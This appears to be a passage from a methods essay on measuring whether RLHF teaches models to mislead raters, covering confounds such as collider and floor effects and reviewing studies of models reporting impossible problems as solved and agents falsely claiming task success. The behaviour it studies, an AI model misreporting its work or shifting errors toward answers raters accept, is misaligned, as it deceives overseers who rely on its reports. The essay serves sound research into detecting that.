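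A researcher might still want to know whether RLHF made errors more convincing in some way other than length. Comparing answers of equal length can create a false effect, because difficulty also affects length. Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers to easy items and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones, whatever their length. Before training, the policy wrote long answers only to hard items. After training, it writes long answers to everything, and its errors fall equally on easy and hard items. Among long answers, the false positive rate drops from 50% to 35%. RLHF appears to have made errors easier to catch, although raters' acceptance rates for easy and hard items did not change. *Consideration of overadjustment bias in guidelines and tools for systematic reviews* warns of both problems, noting that adjusting for a variable on the causal path usually shrinks the total effect but can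 bias it in any direction.

Scores that reflect how easy an answer is to check have a different flaw. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) discusses variables that influence a supposed cause but have no other connection with the outcome. In linear systems, adjusting for such a variable increases any existing confounding. For example, suppose half the variation in checkability comes from whether raters have an answer key, and half from a kind of difficulty that nobody measured. Comparing only items with the same key status removes the half that causes no confounding, which in a linear model doubles the false association between checkability and error.

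These are further reasons to fix the score before training and to base it only on how hard items are to solve.

### Keeping only some of the answers

A collider is a variable that two others both influence. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* explains that analysing only cases with a particular value of a collider can distort the association between its two causes, or create one where none exists. *Reducing bias in experimental ecology through directed acyclic graphs* shows that this can happen even in a controlled experiment, using one in which researchers grew seedlings of 12 Chilean rainforest trees in high and low light and measured their growth after five or six months. More seedlings died in low light, and slow growers are generally more likely to die. The surviving low-light seedlings were therefore probably the faster growers, which would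 make low light look less harmful to growth than it was.

An analysis of wrong answers has the same structure. In the diagram, training and the subtlety of the likely mistake both have arrows to whether the answer is wrong. This is why the false positive rate could rise in the earlier examples, sometimes even on items that both policies got wrong, when honest training only removed obvious mistakes.

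Researchers can make a similar selection by keeping only items that some model has solved. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) measures how hard tasks are for AI agents by the number of tokens in the shortest successful attempt. This measure is somewhat informative, since a rarely passed task had a 75% chance of needing more tokens than a more tractable one. But it exists only for the 346 tasks that an agent passed at least once. Controlling for it would mean dropping every task that no agent passed, and those are the tasks where a policy can gain the most from looking right.

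Dropping unsolved items can even reverse a result. Suppose a test has 100 items in each combination of easy or hard and checkable or uncheckable. A panel of comparison models solves every easy item, 80 of the hard checkable items and 20 of the hard uncheckable ones, perhaps because developers could not grade uncheckable items automatically during training. An honest policy gets 10% of easy items and 60% of hard items wrong. A misleading policy has the same error rates, except that it gets 80% of hard uncheckable items wrong.

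| Policy | Items analysed | Uncheckable items wrong | Checkable items wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | All | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Honest | Solved by the panel | 22 of 120 (18%) | 58 of 180 (32%) |
| Misleading | All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Misleading | Solved by the panel | 26 of 120 (22%) | 58 of 180 (32%) |

Among the solved items, both policies appear to err less where raters cannot check, because the panel solved few of the hard uncheckable items, which leaves mostly easy ones. Comparing hard items only with hard items would correct this, but the comparison would rest on the 20 of 100 hard uncheckable items that the panel solved. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) point out in *Collider scope* that researchers often assume selection affects averages but not associations, and argue that this assumption is unsafe.

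### Floors and ceilings

When a policy gets nearly all of a group of hard items wrong, its error rate can't be much higher on uncheckable items than on checkable ones. If it gets 95% of the group wrong, and half of the items are uncheckable, the largest possible gap is 100% against 90%. With 40 items, that would be 20 of 20 against 18 of 20, which could easily be chance. The causal diagram still has an arrow from training to errors on uncheckable items, but the error rate is too close to 100% to rise much.

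The false positive rate has a similar limit. If raters accept 95 of 100 wrong answers before training, they can accept at most five more afterward. Even if they accept all five and still accept the other 95, the exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Training might have made the answers convincing enough to fool experts, but this comparison could not detect that at the 0.05 level.

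Akimitsu found that adding an irrelevant passage to economics problems reduced accuracy most on problems that models rated as easy, possibly because models already fail most of the hard ones and have less accuracy to lose there. The truncated passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task created another kind of floor effect, because a policy that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones cannot move its errors to particular questions.

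Researchers can avoid these limits by choosing items that the policy solves about half the time, and by giving raters enough time or tools that they accept roughly half of its errors before training. Asking raters for a confidence level instead of a yes or no also leaves more room for their ratings to change. These methods don't help with items that the policy cannot solve at all, where it is better to measure whether the policy reports that it has failed.

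### Reporting impossible problems as solved

In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked this question using pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a twin made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. Two independent numerical methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. The main test used 30 pairs and 14 models. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn them that a problem could be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it said "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer.

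Pairing separates two reasons for a false claim of success. A model that fails the valid problem may simply lack the skill to notice the flaw in its twin, whereas a model that solves the valid problem has shown that it can do the relevant mechanics. A separate set of 25 valid problems measured solving ability. These are the results for nine of the models:

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Valid twins wrongly rejected (of 30) |
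|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

The five models that solved between 13 and 19 valid problems rejected from 3 to 28 impossible ones, so solving ability explains only part of the difference. The two models in the bottom rows solved no valid problems. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, rejected more valid twins than impossible ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so its ten rejections don't show whether it noticed a flaw.

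Some "solved" reports are more misleading than others. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down, and the loads should lift its left end by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows the end moving *down* by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported "solved". Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the false reading.

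Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 answered a corrected problem. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer. An engineer who read the whole reply would know what had happened, but software that read only the status would miss it, so whether such a reply misleads depends on who checks it and how. AI raters made these classifications with support from numerical checks, and no human expert has validated them.

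The reply format also mattered. In a warned version, Yang and Wang told models to check for flaws and replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed", plus a defect type and a reason. On the nine pairs tested, rejections rose from 3 to 9 for Opus 5, from 1 to 9 for Opus 4.8 and from 0 to 8 for Sonnet 5, but five models also rejected more valid problems. Later they changed only the status field and did not tell models to check. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the original format in the same period, and Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. Three of the four retested models solved fewer valid twins. Some of the false "solved" reports may therefore have occurred because the available labels fit poorly with what the model had found, although the new field may also have prompted models to check more carefully.

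The retest also shows how unstable such measurements can be. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but it rejected only 12 about a day later with the same prompt, and its advantage over Opus 4.8 largely disappeared. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its behaviour varies that much.

Selection affects this study too. Yang and Wang chose the problem types partly because Sonnet 5 had failed early examples of them, which makes Sonnet 5 look worse than it would on a neutral set. They also compared models only on problem pairs where both models had solved the valid version, and they acknowledge that this selects on an outcome. They tested only finished models, so the results cannot show whether any of these models learned to report success from raters' approval.

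### Do false claims become more common on harder tasks?

If difficulty triggers misleading, models should present a larger share of their failures as successes on harder tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the reverse on AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate simulated email, payment and shopping apps. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes, and the agent separately records "success" or "fail". When agents failed, they recorded success 88.2% of the time at the lowest difficulty level, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest.

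This counts against difficulty as a general trigger, but the result has limits. The models are from around the time of GPT-4o. Advani included only two of four agent designs, because the other two recorded success whenever they finished, so their reports could not vary with difficulty. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that stopped without a report. If agents stopped more often on hard tasks, including those runs would make the fall with difficulty steeper.

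False claims could still become more frequent as tasks get harder, even though each failure is less likely to be reported as a success. If agents failed 40%, 70% and 90% of tasks at the three difficulty levels (invented figures), 35%, 53% and 63% of all attempts would end in a false claim.

Advani's other benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failed airline and retail runs, compared with 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer can also see and change the state of the system. This fits the idea that false claims are more common where nobody else can check. The telecom tasks were probably easier, since agents succeeded in 89% of telecom runs and 78% of the others, but on AppWorld easier tasks had more false claims per failure. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Advani warns that telecom is only one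 domain, with just 15 false claims, and may differ in other ways.

Some agents claim completion so often that harder tasks can hardly increase the share of failures they report as successes. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) deliberately made web tasks harder. Four of six text-based agents ended 99–100% of these runs by declaring the task complete, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. A false claim of completion can also be an honest mistake. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order.

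The type of task may matter more than its difficulty. *EVIDENT* (2026) tested agents that use a graphical interface, comparing how often they appeared to complete a task with how often the right evidence supported their result. Both rates fell as tasks got harder. The gap between them was much larger when agents had to infer unstated requirements or interpret images than when they only had to match words on the screen. The difficulty scale was based on the number of pieces of evidence required and the length of the instructions, neither of which an agent's training can change.

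Tasks that no agent can complete avoid the need for a difficulty scale, but researchers have to verify that they are impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), the researchers removed the tools that a task required, and agents frequently carried on and sometimes still produced correct output. In 91 of 100 such cases that they inspected, the agent answered directly without using any required tool, possibly from memorised solutions. Counting these as false claims of success would be wrong.

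Even when agents cannot fulfill a request, false claims of completion can be fairly rare. *Empty Commitments* (2026) gave four open-weight models requests they could not fulfill. The models promised something they could not deliver in 37.2% of responses, but claimed to have already done it in only 8.7%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks blocked by a tool failure, and found substantially fewer false claims when models followed a structured reporting policy. This result, like Yang and Wang's experiment with the status field, suggests that researchers should keep the reporting format fixed when comparing difficulty levels.

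### What repeated attempts at one item reveal

Asking a policy the same question many times seems to offer a way around the confound. Difficulty might make a policy err at random, while a learned habit of misleading might make it err the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide a method for separating these two kinds of error:

error = bias² + variance.

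Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance, so it is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way.

The squared-error version is the easiest to calculate by hand. For a question with four options, each answer becomes four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Bias² is the squared distance between the correct answer and the policy's average answer, and variance is the average squared distance of individual answers from that average. If the correct answer is A, a policy that always answers B has a bias² of 2, a variance of 0 and an incoherence of 0. A policy that guesses evenly among all four options has an average of 0.25 for each, which gives a bias² of 0.75, a variance of 0.75 and an incoherence of 0.5. A policy that guesses evenly among the three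 *wrong* options has a bias² of 1.33 and a variance of 0.67. Its incoherence is only a third because its answers consistently avoid A.

Hägele and colleagues applied several versions of this decomposition to science questions, general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per item. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Questions with longer reasoning also had lower accuracy, so reasoning length partly reflects difficulty. But the pattern also held among attempts at the same question, where those with longer-than-median reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. The question's difficulty cannot explain this difference, but the result does not show that long reasoning causes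 incoherence, since incoherence may instead make the reasoning longer.

Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Averaging several attempts reduced variance and left bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. This does not imply that models rarely learn to mislead raters. They believe the training objectives behind their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified, and they expect bias to dominate where objectives are badly specified. Rewarding whatever fallible raters approve is one such objective.

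Repeated sampling can estimate how often a policy solves an item and distinguish a stable mistake from a one-off slip, but it can't determine whether the policy is able to solve the item at all. If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

A policy that repeats the same mistake may still be honest. If it has learned a wrong date for a battle, it will give that date every time, regardless of what its raters approve. Consistency also depends on the kind of model. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models varied their answers. A misleading policy may also be inconsistent. It could choose a different wrong option on each attempt and argue for each one equally well, so that raters accept nearly all of them. Researchers should therefore measure how often raters accept the wrong answers, as well as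 how much the answers vary.

Repeated attempts are more informative when the researcher has them from both before and after RLHF. Suppose the starting policy answers an item correctly in 6 of 30 attempts, gives wrong answer B in 8 and gives wrong answer C in 16. Raters usually accept B and reject C. If training only made the policy more consistent, C should become more frequent, since it was already the most common answer. If the trained policy instead gives B in 22 attempts and C in 2, its accuracy is unchanged but its errors have moved to the answer that raters accept. A similar shift across many items would be good evidence of optimised misleading, especially if a copy of the starting policy rewarded for correct answers did not show it. However, the researcher has to choose the items using one batch of attempts from the starting policy and measure the shift against another, because items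 chosen for an unusually high count of C will tend to show a lower count in any new batch, even without training.
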